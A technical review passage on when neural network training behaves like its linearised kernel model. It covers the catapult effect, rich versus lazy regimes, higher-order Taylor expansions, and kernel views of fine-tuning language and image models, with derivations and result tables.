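### Why a good fit doesn't mean that training was linear

A close match between a network and its after-kernel explains the final predictor in terms of fixed features, but gives little information about how training produced those features. Even a highly nonlinear run can produce a close match because, as with the centred children, the tangent features of a network that ends in a trainable linear layer can always represent that network's own function.

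When a two-layer linear network is trained on anisotropic inputs, its kernel rotates while the loss is falling, so the conditions for silent alignment fail. Atanasov and colleagues show that the trained network is still the kernel regression solution for its final kernel.

Testing whether training was lazy from a given checkpoint requires the kernel from that checkpoint. In the superconductor and digit experiments, the initial kernel predicted poorly and the final kernel predicted well, which is evidence that training from initialisation was not lazy. A theory can use the final kernel without assuming that training was lazy. *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (2026) bounds a trained model's error on new data using the Jacobian at the trained weights, and doesn't require the kernel to stay fixed or the weights to stay near their starting point. The bound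 depends on how far the trained features can be compressed into a few directions, so it can reflect the concentration that Baratin and colleagues measured, which a theory based on the initial kernel leaves out.

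## What does full training do that the linearised model cannot?

Full training can adapt its features to the target, reach a different solution from the same data, and recover from learning rates at which the linearised model diverges. A linearised model can also perform worse because its linear problem is badly conditioned and gradient descent stops long before solving it. Solving the linear problem exactly removes only this last difference.

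### Learning a single neuron

The clearest proved advantage of moving features concerns a very simple target:

y = φ(w*·x) + noise

The inputs x are drawn uniformly from the sphere of radius √d in d dimensions. The target is a single neuron with activation φ, and its output depends only on the component of x along an unknown unit vector w*. If φ is known, only the d entries of w* remain to be found.

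Misiakiewicz and Montanari show that a linearised two-layer network, expanded at random initial weights, learns this target one polynomial degree at a time. Suppose the number of training examples N is at most d^(ℓ+1−δ) for some small positive δ, and the network has sufficiently more weights than examples. As d grows, the error in excess of the noise is then at least

b_ℓ = Σ_(k>ℓ) (1/k!) · (E[φ(G) He_k(G)])²

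Here G is a standard Gaussian variable and He_k is the Hermite polynomial of degree k. Each term of the sum is the degree-k part of φ, so b_ℓ is the total from all degrees above ℓ. Unless φ is a polynomial, b_ℓ is positive for every ℓ, and no sample size that grows as a fixed power of d brings the error to zero.

The reason is that the initial features have no preferred direction. To fit the cubic part of the target, the model has to estimate a coefficient for every independent cubic pattern in the inputs. With d = 100 there are 171,600 such patterns, even though the target depends on only one direction.

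Take φ(t) = erf(3t/√2), a smooth S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. It is an odd function, so only odd degrees contribute.

| Number of training examples | Value at d = 100 | Share of the target's variance that the linearised network misses |
|---|---|---|
| Well below d³ | 1 million | at least 19.6% |
| Well below d⁵ | 10 billion | at least 8.8% |
| Well below d⁷ | 100 trillion | at least 4.8% |

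These shares hold in the limit of large d, so they are only approximate at d = 100. A linear function of the inputs captures 80% of the variance, so the linearised network can learn most of this target easily, but the remaining 20% is harder to learn.

Now train a single neuron, σ(w·x) with σ = φ, by ordinary gradient descent on w. Misiakiewicz and Montanari cite a theorem for the case where σ is bounded, always increasing and has three bounded derivatives. Given at least C·d·log d examples, for some constant C, the training loss has exactly one minimum, gradient descent reaches it from any starting point, and the excess error there is at most

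C √(d log N / N)

At d = 100, d log d is about 460. The neuron needs so few examples because training can turn its one feature towards w*, instead of fitting the target with a huge number of fixed features.

The comparison favours the neuron in one respect, because it already has the right φ. Misiakiewicz and Montanari also point out that, oddly, adding neurons seems to make learning harder, since one neuron learns the target easily but a very wide network in the lazy regime can't learn it from any polynomial number of examples. They attribute this to the 1/√n scaling that makes the wide network lazy. Under the mean-field 1/n scaling, they expect a wide network to learn the target from a number of examples proportional to d. They don't fully prove this, but symmetry reduces each neuron to three numbers (its output weight, its component along w* and the length of the rest), and numerical solutions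 of the reduced equations support it.

The lower bound applies to features that don't depend on the target, so it doesn't rule out linearising at a later checkpoint. After the single large gradient step that Lobo and colleagues analyse, the kernel already gives more weight to the direction w*. Their analysis requires φ to have a linear part, meaning E[φ′(G)] ≠ 0. For a target such as (w*·x)² − 1, this average is zero, so the step has no linear signal from which to find w*.

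### Training above the linearised model's speed limit

With squared loss, the linearised model diverges once the learning rate exceeds 2/λ_max, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of its kernel. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, found that real networks can train well above this limit. In what the paper calls the catapult effect, the loss first rises sharply, then the curvature falls and training converges.

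A two-layer linear network with n hidden units is enough to derive it. On one training example with x = 1 and target 0, the output is f = u·v/√n, where u and v are the two layers' weight vectors, and the loss is ½f². The kernel is the single number

λ = (‖u‖² + ‖v‖²) / n

A gradient step replaces u by u − (ηf/√n)v and v by v − (ηf/√n)u. Multiplying out the new output and the new kernel gives

f_(t+1) = (1 − ηλ_t + η²f_t²/n) f_t

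λ_(t+1) = λ_t + (ηf_t²/n)(ηλ_t − 4)

These equations are exact. The linearised model drops the terms divided by n, so λ stays at λ_0 and each step multiplies the output by 1 − ηλ_0. If η is above 2/λ_0, this factor is below −1, so the output changes sign at every step and its magnitude grows without bound.

The real network starts in the same way. But as long as η is below 4/λ_0, the bracket ηλ_t − 4 is negative and every step lowers λ. The reduction is negligible until f grows to about √n, when it becomes large. Once λ drops below 2/η, the output can shrink to zero. If η is above 4/λ_0, each step raises λ instead and the network diverges too. The catapult window in this model is therefore

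2/λ_0 < η < 4/λ_0

With n = 100, λ_0 = 2 and f_0 = 1, the window for η runs from 1 to 2. At η = 1.5, λ has to fall below 1.33.

| Step | Linearised output | Network output | Network's λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | −2 | −1.98 | 1.99 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.74 | 1.93 |
| 3 | −8 | −5.88 | 1.69 |
| 4 | 16 | 4.47 | 0.93 |
| 5 | −32 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The number of steps a network takes to leave its linearisation grows only logarithmically with its width n. If the output doubles at each step, it reaches √n after about three steps for n = 100 and about ten for n = 1,000,000. Width therefore doesn't prevent the catapult if training continues long enough. *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) finds that the change of behaviour at 2/λ_0 becomes sharper as n grows, and so compares it to a phase transition.

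Lewkowycz and colleagues found the same regimes in fully connected, convolutional and residual networks trained on squared loss. For ReLU networks the upper limit was higher, at about 12/λ_0. The initial rise in the loss ended within ten steps in a fully connected network trained on handwritten digits and a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10.

The effect on accuracy is less uniform. When all runs had the same number of steps, the best learning rate was always above 2/λ_0, but that comparison puts small rates at a disadvantage because they change the weights less per step. Lewkowycz and colleagues therefore also compared runs with the same product of learning rate and number of steps, then finished every run at the same low rate. The wide residual network still did best above 2/λ_0. A convolutional network did equally well at all rates up to the maximum, and its accuracy did not correlate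 with the curvature.

In one experiment, they trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer on 512 digits and linearised it at step 0 and at step 10, after the catapult. The model linearised at step 10 matched the real network's accuracy at learning rates up to about 4/λ_0. The first few steps had moved the network to a point where its linearisation was stable at the same learning rate, so linearising slightly later removed the disagreement with real training.

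Lewkowycz and colleagues left cross-entropy to future work. *Implicit bias of deep linear networks in the large learning rate phase* (2020) finds a catapult effect in deep linear classifiers trained with the closely related logistic loss, and the effect depends on whether the two classes are separable.

### The same functions, but a different solution

Even at a tiny learning rate, and even when two models can represent exactly the same functions, full training can pick a different one. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, show how the scale of the initial weights controls this choice. Their main example is a diagonal linear network, in which each input coordinate has its own weights. A two-layer version is

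f(x) = Σ_i β_i x_i, with β_i = u_i² − v_i²

All the weights start at the same value α, so every β_i starts at zero. Gradient flow changes each weight at a rate proportional to the weight itself, which makes the weights grow or shrink exponentially:

u_i = α e^(s_i/2) and v_i = α e^(−s_i/2), so β_i = 2α² sinh(s_i)

The exponent s_i is the sum of the training errors over time, each multiplied by coordinate i of its example. With one training example, s_i is therefore νx_i for some number ν, and training raises ν until the output reaches the target.

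When α is large, s_i stays small and sinh(s_i) is nearly s_i. The coefficients are then proportional to the coordinates of x, which gives the exact fit whose coefficients have the smallest sum of squares (the minimum-ℓ2 solution). When α is small, s_i has to become large, and sinh grows exponentially in that range. A coordinate with a slightly larger s_i then gets a far larger coefficient, and training approaches the exact fit whose coefficients have the smallest sum of absolute values (the minimum-ℓ1 solution), which tends to have many zeros.

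For any number of examples that the model can fit exactly, gradient flow ends at the fit that minimises

Σ_i [β_i arcsinh(β_i / 2α²) − √(β_i² + 4α⁴)]

Apart from a constant, each term is close to β_i²/(4α²) for large α. For small α it is dominated by |β_i| · log(1/α²).

Suppose the only training example is x = (1, 2), with target 2. Any coefficients with β_1 + 2β_2 = 2 fit it.

| Training | β_1 | β_2 | Output for the new input (1, 0) |
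|---|---|---|---|
| Linearised, any α | 0.400 | 0.800 | 0.400 |
| Full, α = 10 | 0.400 | 0.800 | 0.400 |
| Full, α = 1 | 0.394 | 0.803 | 0.394 |
| Full, α = 0.1 | 0.097 | 0.952 | 0.097 |
| Full, α = 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.995 | 0.010 |

The linearised model's kernel is 8α² x·x'. Changing α only rescales it, and the scale cancels in kernel regression, so the linearised model ends at the ℓ2 solution for every α.

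The small-α solution is better only if the true function is sparse. If the true coefficients were 0.4 and 0.8, the linearised model would recover them exactly and full training with α = 0.01 would not. But when only a few of many inputs matter, the ℓ1 preference can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. For random inputs in d dimensions with k relevant coordinates, ℓ1 regression needs roughly k log d examples, while the ℓ2 solution generally needs about d.

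Woodworth and colleagues extend the analysis to deeper diagonal networks and demonstrate the same transition experimentally in matrix factorisation and in nonlinear networks.

### Long plateaus and sudden drops

With small initial weights, a real network's training loss can also plateau and then drop abruptly. Under gradient flow on squared loss, a linearised model's training loss is a sum of decaying exponentials, so it falls fastest at the start and then ever more slowly.

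Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Quadratic Forms*, explain such jumps by expanding a layer around zero weights. At that point the first derivatives vanish for most common architectures, because each unit multiplies at least two weights that are both zero. A model linearised exactly there has no tangent features and can't learn anything. The first useful term is quadratic:

f(x) ≈ f(0) + Σ_i w_iᵀ A(x) w_i

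Each w_i holds all the weights of one unit, and the matrix A(x) depends on the architecture and the input. When the data let one treat the error patterns separately, the strength z_k of each learned feature follows

dz_k/dt = (r_k − C_k z_k) z_k

where r_k measures how strongly the data favour the feature and C_k sets its final size. This is the equation for a population that grows exponentially until it reaches a limit. From a small initial size ε, a feature takes a time of about (1/r_k) log(1/ε) to become visible. If two features have r = 1 and r = 0.5 and both start at ε = 0.0001, they emerge at times of about 9 and 18, with a plateau in between.

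In experiments with a perceptron, a convolutional layer and two kinds of attention layer, the quadratic model matched training almost exactly when the initial weights had a spread of 0.01, but differed visibly from the real layers at a spread of 0.2. The targets came from a quadratic model of the same kind, which favoured the approximation.

The quadratic term captures the timing of early learning better than it captures nonlinear functions. For a two-layer perceptron, this term is linear in x, so it cannot fit the steep S-shaped neuron exactly. In an attention layer with trainable value and output weights, the query and key weights, which decide where the layer attends, enter only at fourth order. Ziyin and colleagues also saw plateaus that the quadratic model doesn't predict, and they attribute them to cubic and higher terms.

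### When the linear problem is merely hard to solve

Poor conditioning can produce a large gap without any of these effects, as in the lazy image classifiers of Chizat and colleagues, which couldn't fit their training data in the time available. Unlike the linearised model, full training can overcome this by enlarging the kernel eigenvalues of the error patterns it needs to fit.

The problem also occurs in language models. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) measured the curvature of a linearised language model with 150 million parameters, resolving eigenvalues down to about a millionth of the largest. In the tail, the eigenvalues fell roughly as rank^(−0.96), so a pattern ranked 1,000 times lower had an eigenvalue about 760 times smaller. Adam's gradient rescaling didn't change this exponent, so switching from plain gradient descent to Adam doesn't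 remove the slow tail.

### Do more Taylor terms close the gap?

If linearisation fails because it drops the higher-order terms, restoring some of them should help. For the neuron a · max(0, v·x) expanded at a = 2, v = 1, the second-order term adds x(a − 2)(v − 1) for positive inputs. The expansion then gives the exact output, 6x, at a = 3, v = 2. For negative inputs, the expansion is zero at every order, so it cannot predict that the unit will switch on if v becomes negative.

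In *Taylorized Training*, Bai, Krause and colleagues (2020) trained Taylor expansions of orders one to four on CIFAR-10 from random initialisation. They used two four-layer convolutional networks and two 16-layer wide residual networks, with cross-entropy loss and the large initial learning rates that suit ordinary training. The table gives test accuracy.

| Network | Order 1 (linearised) | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 | Full network |
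|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow convolutional | 41.3% | 61.6% | 69.3% | 71.8% | 81.6% |
| Wide convolutional | 49.0% | 70.1% | 75.3% | 76.2% | 85.9% |
| Narrower residual | 50.2% | 65.8% | 72.6% | 75.6% | 88.1% |
| Wider residual | 55.3% | 71.7% | 76.9% | 78.7% | 91.7% |

The second-order term alone closes 41% to 57% of the gap. The gains then shrink quickly. Going from third to fourth order adds at most three points, and the fourth-order models remain 10 to 13 points behind the full networks.

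Higher-order expansions also match the full network's predictions more closely. Bai and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between the change in each expanded model's test-set outputs and the change in the full network's. For the narrow convolutional network, the cosine stayed above 0.8 throughout training for the third- and fourth-order models. The distance each layer's weights moved was also much closer to the full network's in the fourth-order model than in the linearised one.

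These numbers don't isolate the effect of the missing terms, because every expansion used the learning rate and schedule chosen for the full network, and the linearised model may have needed smaller steps. Linearised convolutional networks have scored well above 55% on CIFAR-10 under settings chosen for them, though with other architectures. Part of the improvement from first to second order could therefore come from the second-order model training better at a large learning rate. The two-layer linear network from the catapult derivation supports this possibility. Its output is quadratic in its weights, so its second-order expansion is exact and reproduces the whole catapult. *Catapult Dynamics and Phase Transitions in Quadratic Nets* (2023) studies the effect in a broader family of quadratic models.

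Bai and colleagues also analyse a two-layer network of width m with smooth activations, trained by gradient flow for a fixed time. They prove that the order-k expansion differs from the network by at most a constant times m^(−k/2). At a width of 10,000, m^(−k/2) is 0.01 for the linearised model (k = 1) and 0.0001 for the second-order model (k = 2). The theorem covers the lazy scaling and infinitesimal learning rates, so they consider it relevant mainly to the early stage of practical training.

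A quadratic model's tangent features can change during training, but this doesn't guarantee better predictions. *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) notes that a small quadratic term can raise or lower the test error, and that datasets that show either effect are easy to construct.

In Fort and colleagues' spawning experiments, adding the second-order term lowered the error but didn't substitute for the parent's early training. An expansion taken too early seems to describe the wrong region of weight space, and one more term doesn't make it accurate far enough from the checkpoint.

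### A quadratic loss on a linearised language model

Meterez and colleagues use "quadratic model" in a different sense. Their loss is quadratic, but their network is linearised, so the model still leaves out the network's second-order terms.

They trained their language model on 3 billion tokens of web text with Adam and saved a checkpoint after every 10% of training. From each checkpoint they trained the linearised network for another 10%, once with the usual cross-entropy loss and once with its quadratic approximation. They kept the same optimiser state, learning-rate schedule and batch size. They then put the resulting weights, averaged over recent steps, back into the real network and measured its loss, a kind of test that Fort and colleagues' WideResNet had failed.

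The table shows how long each model predicted the real network's improvement since the checkpoint to within 10%, as a percentage of the whole training run. The maximum is 10%. The first figure is for cross-entropy and the second is for the quadratic loss. Batch sizes are in sequences of 1,024 tokens.

| Checkpoint | Batch of 1 | Batch of 64 | Batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of training | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.3 / 0.3 |
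| 50% | 1.0 / 0.0 | 1.0 / 0.0 | 2.3 / 1.9 |
| 70% | 4.5 / 1.0 | 3.5 / 1.9 | 7.7 / 4.8 |
| 90% | 10.0 / 9.0 | 10.0 / 8.4 | 10.0 / 10.0 |

Early in training, the real network diverges from its linearisation almost immediately. By the last tenth of training, the linearised model predicts the remaining improvement well. The learning rate in these runs decayed to a tenth of its peak, which should help the two agree late in training, but Meterez and colleagues report a similar pattern with a constant rate. Simplifying the loss makes the linearised model less accurate mainly in the middle of training, where the cross-entropy version stays accurate for longer.

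Meterez and colleagues also tested how close these runs were to the point where the linearised model becomes unstable. They froze Adam's rescaling, trained the quadratic model from several checkpoints, and multiplied the learning rate and batch size by factors between ¼ and 4. To stop rare tokens from causing spikes, they removed the 1% of sequences with the most extreme curvature. At small and medium batch sizes, training was close to a stability limit set by batch noise, so reducing the batch size could make the quadratic model diverge. At the largest batch size, training was close to the limit set by curvature alone, the counterpart for Adam of η = 2/λ_max. A modest change to the settings can therefore make the linearised model diverge even where it predicts the next stretch of training, whereas the real network may be able to adjust its curvature and keep training.

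## Does fine-tuning a pretrained model stay close to linear?

Fine-tuning a pretrained language model can stay close to linear when a prompt makes the new task resemble pretraining and there are few training examples. On other tasks, and in the image models tested so far, ordinary fine-tuning is clearly nonlinear. Training the linearised model directly can still reach nearly the same accuracy. Almost all the evidence comes from small models.

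### Why linearise at pretrained weights?

Pretrained weights are a late spawn point, so their tangent features already contain much of what the model has learned. Fine-tuning also tends to be short and to move the weights little. If the pretrained model nearly solves the new task, the initial error is small, which lowers the laziness criterion κ. But fine-tuning changes the task, so the initial error can be large, unlike when a child continues its parent's training.

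The forum post *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features*, inspired by Yang and Hu's work on infinitely wide networks, objects to using lazy models to explain fine-tuning at all. It argues that a network that is lazy from random initialisation can't transfer features from one task to another. Its hidden units compute almost the same functions after pretraining as before, so the second task gets the same random features as the first.

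With squared loss, a lazy network trained on a second task keeps only the part of its first-task function that kernel regression can't rebuild from that function's values on the second task's training inputs. Centring removes this same part. The first task therefore affects the result only through the network's old predictions. If we flip the sign of the second task's targets, a leftover that helped now hurts, even though the task still needs the same features. The post's author gives this example in the comments and concedes that a lazy network can transfer in this trivial sense.

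Linearising at the pretrained weights avoids the objection, because ordinary nonlinear pretraining has already changed the features. A commenter on the post cited a study by Maddox and colleagues that trained a network by SGD on one task and used the trained network's kernel on others. The post's author correctly replied that this doesn't show that the initial kernel can transfer, but linearised fine-tuning doesn't need it to, because it uses the kernel after pretraining. Wei and colleagues (2022) also tested kernels at pretrained weights on several image-recognition tasks and got accuracy within six percentage points of real fine-tuning.

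### Language models with a prompt

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested whether fine-tuning is close to linear. They used RoBERTa-base, which has about 125 million weights and was pretrained to fill in missing words. They fine-tuned it on 14 text-classification tasks, with 16 or 64 training examples per class.

Standard fine-tuning puts a new classifier on top of the model, while prompt-based fine-tuning turns the task into filling in a blank. To classify a film review, for example, one can add "It was" and a blank after the review, then compare the model's scores for "great" and "terrible".

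Malladi and colleagues counted a run as showing "kernel behaviour" if it passed three tests:

1. Kernel regression with the pretrained model's tangent features reaches at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's performance.
2. Putting the fine-tuned weights into the linearised model gives at least half of the improvement that fine-tuning gave.
3. The average relative change in the kernel's entries is less than 2.

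Eight of the 14 tasks passed consistently across five random training sets. Malladi and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand, and the last two are loose. A run can pass the second test even if nonlinear effects account for almost half of the improvement, and it can pass the third even if a kernel entry nearly triples. Runs on MNLI and SNLI passed the third test although fine-tuning on those tasks wasn't linear.

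The table compares the test accuracy of prompt-based fine-tuning by SGD with that of kernel regression, using 64 examples per class.

| Task | Fine-tuning | Kernel regression |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| MR (sentiment) | 85.6% | 86.4% |
| AG News (news topic) | 86.8% | 85.6% |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 68.9% | 66.5% |
| MNLI (the same, with three answers) | 68.7% | 60.4% |
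| SNLI (the same, with three answers) | 77.3% | 65.5% |
| TREC (type of question) | 93.2% | 77.8% |

With a prompt, the kernel came within three points of fine-tuning on some tasks where it trailed by as much as 16 points without one.

A theorem in the same paper suggests why. The paper calls a task "natural" if, before any fine-tuning, the derivative of the loss with respect to the model's output goes to zero on every example as the pretrained model gets wider. In other words, an infinitely wide pretrained model would already solve the task. Under some further conditions on the network, fine-tuning on a natural task is lazy because the model needs to change only slightly. A model with a new, randomly initialised classifier can't meet the definition of "natural", since its first predictions are arbitrary however good the pretrained model is.

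Malladi and colleagues think poor prompts explain many of the failures. The TREC prompt was just a colon, which gave the model little indication that it should name a type of question. The MNLI and SNLI prompts joined two sentences with "Maybe" when the second neither followed from nor contradicted the first, and the result was often ungrammatical.

But this explanation doesn't fit all the results. The kernel did poorly on MNLI and SNLI, although the pretrained model was already well above chance on both. The model was near chance on RTE and on QNLI, another sentence-pair task, yet the kernel did better on these two. Starting well above chance therefore doesn't guarantee that fine-tuning will stay close to linear. Malladi and colleagues don't explain the results on these tasks.

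The learning rate also affects how linear fine-tuning is. On AG News, the kernel was almost as accurate as fine-tuning, yet fine-tuning with Adam wasn't linear. Malladi and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning with a very small learning rate could have solved the task linearly, but the search for the best accuracy led to a larger one.

Because practitioners usually fine-tune with Adam, Malladi and colleagues also derived a kernel for its early steps. Early in training, with a small learning rate, Adam moves each weight by roughly the same amount and uses only the sign of its gradient. For a network with one output, a step on the example x' changes the output for x by about

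−η · sign(χ) · J_s(x) · sign(J_s(x'))ᵀ

where χ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output on x'. The size of the error drops out, and so does the size of each tangent feature of x'. The resulting kernel isn't symmetric: training on x' can affect x differently from the way training on x affects x'. It also applies only early in training, since later Adam steps depend on the history of the gradients.

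### LoRA starts with nearly the same kernel

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the computing resources needed for fine-tuning by training far fewer weights. It freezes each chosen weight matrix W and adds a product BA, where B and A are two thin matrices. In the version that Malladi and colleagues analyse, B starts with random entries and A starts at zero, so the model's output is unchanged at first.

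At that point, the derivatives with respect to B are zero, because B is multiplied by A. The derivatives with respect to A are the full matrix's derivatives multiplied by Bᵀ. LoRA's tangent features are therefore a random projection of the full model's. Random projections onto enough dimensions approximately preserve inner products, so LoRA's kernel is close to the full kernel if the rank of BA is high enough.

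Malladi and colleagues prove that if full fine-tuning by SGD is lazy, then LoRA with SGD is lazy too and follows almost the same path. In their experiments with prompts, the two methods had similar accuracy on several tasks. The theorem doesn't explain why LoRA works when full fine-tuning is nonlinear.

### Image models and task vectors

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, found that fine-tuning was nonlinear in CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. They fine-tuned three sizes of its image network, a vision transformer, on eight tasks, including recognising satellite photographs, traffic signs and handwritten digits. When they put the fine-tuned weights into the linearised model, as Malladi and colleagues had done, accuracy fell substantially at every size.

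Their published averages imply roughly the following accuracies on single tasks.

| | ViT-B/32 (smallest) | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 (largest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 48% | 55% | 64% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 93% | 94% | 96% |
| The same weights in the linearised model | 70% | 76% | 84% |
| Linearised model, trained directly | 90% | 95% | 95% |

With the weights from ordinary fine-tuning, the linearised model keeps about 47%, 54% and 61% of the improvement at the three model sizes. Two of the three would therefore pass Malladi and colleagues' 50% test on average, so the two papers' conclusions differ partly because they use different thresholds.

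Training the linearised model directly nearly closes the gap. The pretrained features are evidently good enough for these tasks, even though ordinary fine-tuning changes them.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues were mainly interested in combining fine-tuned models. A task vector is the difference between the fine-tuned and pretrained weights. Adding the vectors for several tasks to the pretrained weights can produce one model that does all of them, without further training. Subtracting a vector can make the model forget its task.

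Linearisation removes one source of interference between the vectors. In the network uvx with u = v = 1, raising either weight by 0.5 raises the output at x = 1 by 0.5. Raising both raises it by 1.25, because the product of the two changes adds another 0.25. The linearised model has no such product term, so raising both raises its output by 1.

The table shows average accuracy on the eight tasks after adding all eight vectors, each scaled by the same tuned factor.

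| | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.4% | 75.5% | 85.1% |
| The same vectors in the linearised model | 57.1% | 65.0% | 75.2% |
| Linearised fine-tuning | 76.5% | 81.3% | 88.5% |

Linearised fine-tuning also made forgetting more effective. Subtracting a task's vector from the smallest model cut accuracy on that task from 48.4% to 10.9% with linearised fine-tuning and to 24.0% with ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy on ImageNet, the control task, was about 61% with either method.

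But linearity alone isn't enough to make the vectors combine well. Each vector must also leave the outputs on the other tasks' images unchanged, a property that Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues call weight disentanglement. They found a likely reason for this property in CLIP's kernel, where the eigenvectors that the model used to learn a satellite-image task were concentrated on satellite images and nearly absent from photographs of cars.

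This property came from pretraining. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues started the smallest network from random weights, linearised fine-tuning reached 27.8% accuracy on single tasks and 3.8% after adding the eight vectors, no better than the untrained network. Ordinary fine-tuning from random weights reached 48.5% on single tasks and 5.5% after adding the vectors. The same linear method did far better with pretrained features, which also supports the reply to the transfer objection.

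Researchers have since applied linearised fine-tuning to privacy, continual learning and combining models, according to *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026). Yu and Wang (2024), in *Neural Lineage*, use linearisation to identify which of several pretrained image models a fine-tuned one came from. They put the weight difference between the fine-tuned model and each candidate into the candidate's expansion, then check which result best matches the fine-tuned model's outputs. Because not every model follows the linear theory closely, they multiply the first-order term by an adjustable factor.

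### Penalising distance from the pretrained weights

Instead of hoping that fine-tuning stays linear, one can discourage the weights from moving far. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues minimise

‖f(X; w) − y‖² + (λ/2)‖w − w_s‖²

λ is the strength of the penalty, not an eigenvalue. Let E = ‖f_s(X) − y‖ be the size of the pretrained model's error. As before, G and L_J limit how fast the outputs and the Jacobian change, but now within distance r of the pretrained weights. Three theorems bound how far training departs from the linearised model under gradient flow with a constant penalty.

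**Theorem 2** bounds the movement of the weights:

‖w_t − w_s‖ ≤ 2GE (1 − e^(−λt)) / λ

Without the penalty, the right-hand side is 2GEt, which grows throughout training, like the bounds of Chizat and colleagues. With the penalty, it never exceeds 2GE/λ.

**Theorem 3** bounds the gap between the outputs of full and linearised training:

‖f_t(X) − f_lin,t(X)‖ ≤ 2G²E (4L_J E/λ + 1) · (t − (1 − e^(−λt))/λ)

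**Theorem 4** gives the penalty that keeps the weights within distance r forever:

λ_0 = 2GE / r

If the penalty strength λ is at least λ_0, the output bound holds at all times and simplifies to 2GE(2rL_J + G)t. If λ is smaller, the bound holds only until t = (1/λ) ln(1/(1 − λ/λ_0)).

The theorems are weaker than the abstract's claim that penalised fine-tuning is "equivalent" to learning with the tangent kernel. The bound on the output gap keeps growing with training time, however strong the penalty is. The "+1" in Theorem 3 also limits how much a larger λ can help.

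That term arises because the proof compares full training with the penalty to linearised training without it. A strong penalty keeps the first model from fully fitting the data, while the second still fits it. In the uvx network with target 2 and λ = 50, penalised full training ends at an output of 1.078, while the linearised model without a penalty reaches 2. With the same penalty, the linearised model ends at 1.074. In this example, the penalty makes the two kinds of training agree only when it applies to both.

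The experiments use a slightly different method from the one in the last two theorems. To avoid raising the training loss, Afzal and colleagues apply the penalty only where moving back towards the pretrained weights would lower the loss. With this restriction, the penalty would never apply in the uvx example under gradient flow, because moving back always raises the loss there.

The experiments applied the method to RoBERTa-base with LoRA. They used cross-entropy loss and AdamW, although the theorems assume squared loss and gradient descent. The table gives results for SST-2 and for CoLA, a task of judging whether a sentence is grammatical. The output gap is the distance between the outputs of the fine-tuned model and its linearised counterpart at one point in training.

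| λ | CoLA: weight movement | CoLA: output gap | CoLA: accuracy | SST-2: weight movement | SST-2: output gap | SST-2: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.960 | 1.47 | 79.67% | 2.519 | 2.791 | 91.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.822 | 1.28 | 80.15% | 1.589 | 3.397 | 92.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.695 | 1.32 | 80.15% | 0.700 | 3.331 | 93.0% |
| 1 | 0.615 | 1.27 | 80.24% | 0.520 | 3.217 | 92.8% |
| 2 | 0.526 | 1.25 | 79.38% | 0.424 | 2.957 | 92.4% |
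| 5 | 0.404 | 1.39 | 80.44% | 0.369 | 2.635 | 91.5% |
| 10 | 0.350 | 1.12 | 79.57% | 0.336 | 2.303 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.280 | 1.06 | 74.59% | 0.292 | 1.712 | 89.3% |

The penalty reduces weight movement far more reliably than it reduces nonlinearity. On CoLA, raising λ from 0 to 50 cuts the movement by 71% but the output gap by only 28%, and it lowers accuracy by five points. Setting λ to 10 looks like a better compromise, because it cuts the gap by 24% with almost no loss of accuracy.

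On SST-2, every penalty from λ = 0.1 to 2 made the output gap larger than with no penalty. At λ = 5, the weights moved 85% less than without the penalty, but the gap was only 6% smaller. A small change in the weights is therefore poor evidence that a model has stayed linear. Afzal and colleagues say their analysis of linearity covers only fine-tuning with the explicit penalty.

They also used the kernel to predict how well fine-tuning would go before running it. They computed LoRA's kernel on 32 training examples and measured its condition number, roughly the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest, with a small constant added to both. For a dataset of Yelp reviews, this took about four minutes, while fine-tuning took almost 13 hours.

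When Afzal and colleagues fine-tuned the same layers on different tasks, a lower condition number generally went with higher accuracy, but there were only four tasks, and they differ in many other ways. The condition number was less useful for choosing which weights to fine-tune on a given task. On IMDb film reviews it ranged from about 10 to 5,899, while accuracy stayed between 89.49% and 89.56%. They attribute such mismatches to keeping the added constant fixed when the number and type of trainable weights changed. In a separate test, as they added layers, changes in the kernel's largest eigenvalue mostly tracked changes in training loss.

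### Pretraining can set the regime of fine-tuning

Two pretrained models that compute the same function can still fine-tune differently. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) explains how, using diagonal linear networks like those of Woodworth and colleagues, in which each coefficient β_i comes from products of first-layer and second-layer weights.

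After pretraining, they keep the learned first-layer weights, set the second-layer weights to a chosen size γ, and balance the network so that its output starts at zero. Gradient flow on the new task then ends at the exact fit with the lowest total cost. The cost of each coefficient depends on

m_i = 2(1 + s)(c + √(c² + b_i²)) + γ²

Here b_i is the coefficient the network learned in pretraining, and c is the overall scale of the weights before pretraining. The number s compares the two layers' initial weights, and ranges from −1 (the first layer starts at zero) to 1 (the second layer starts at zero).

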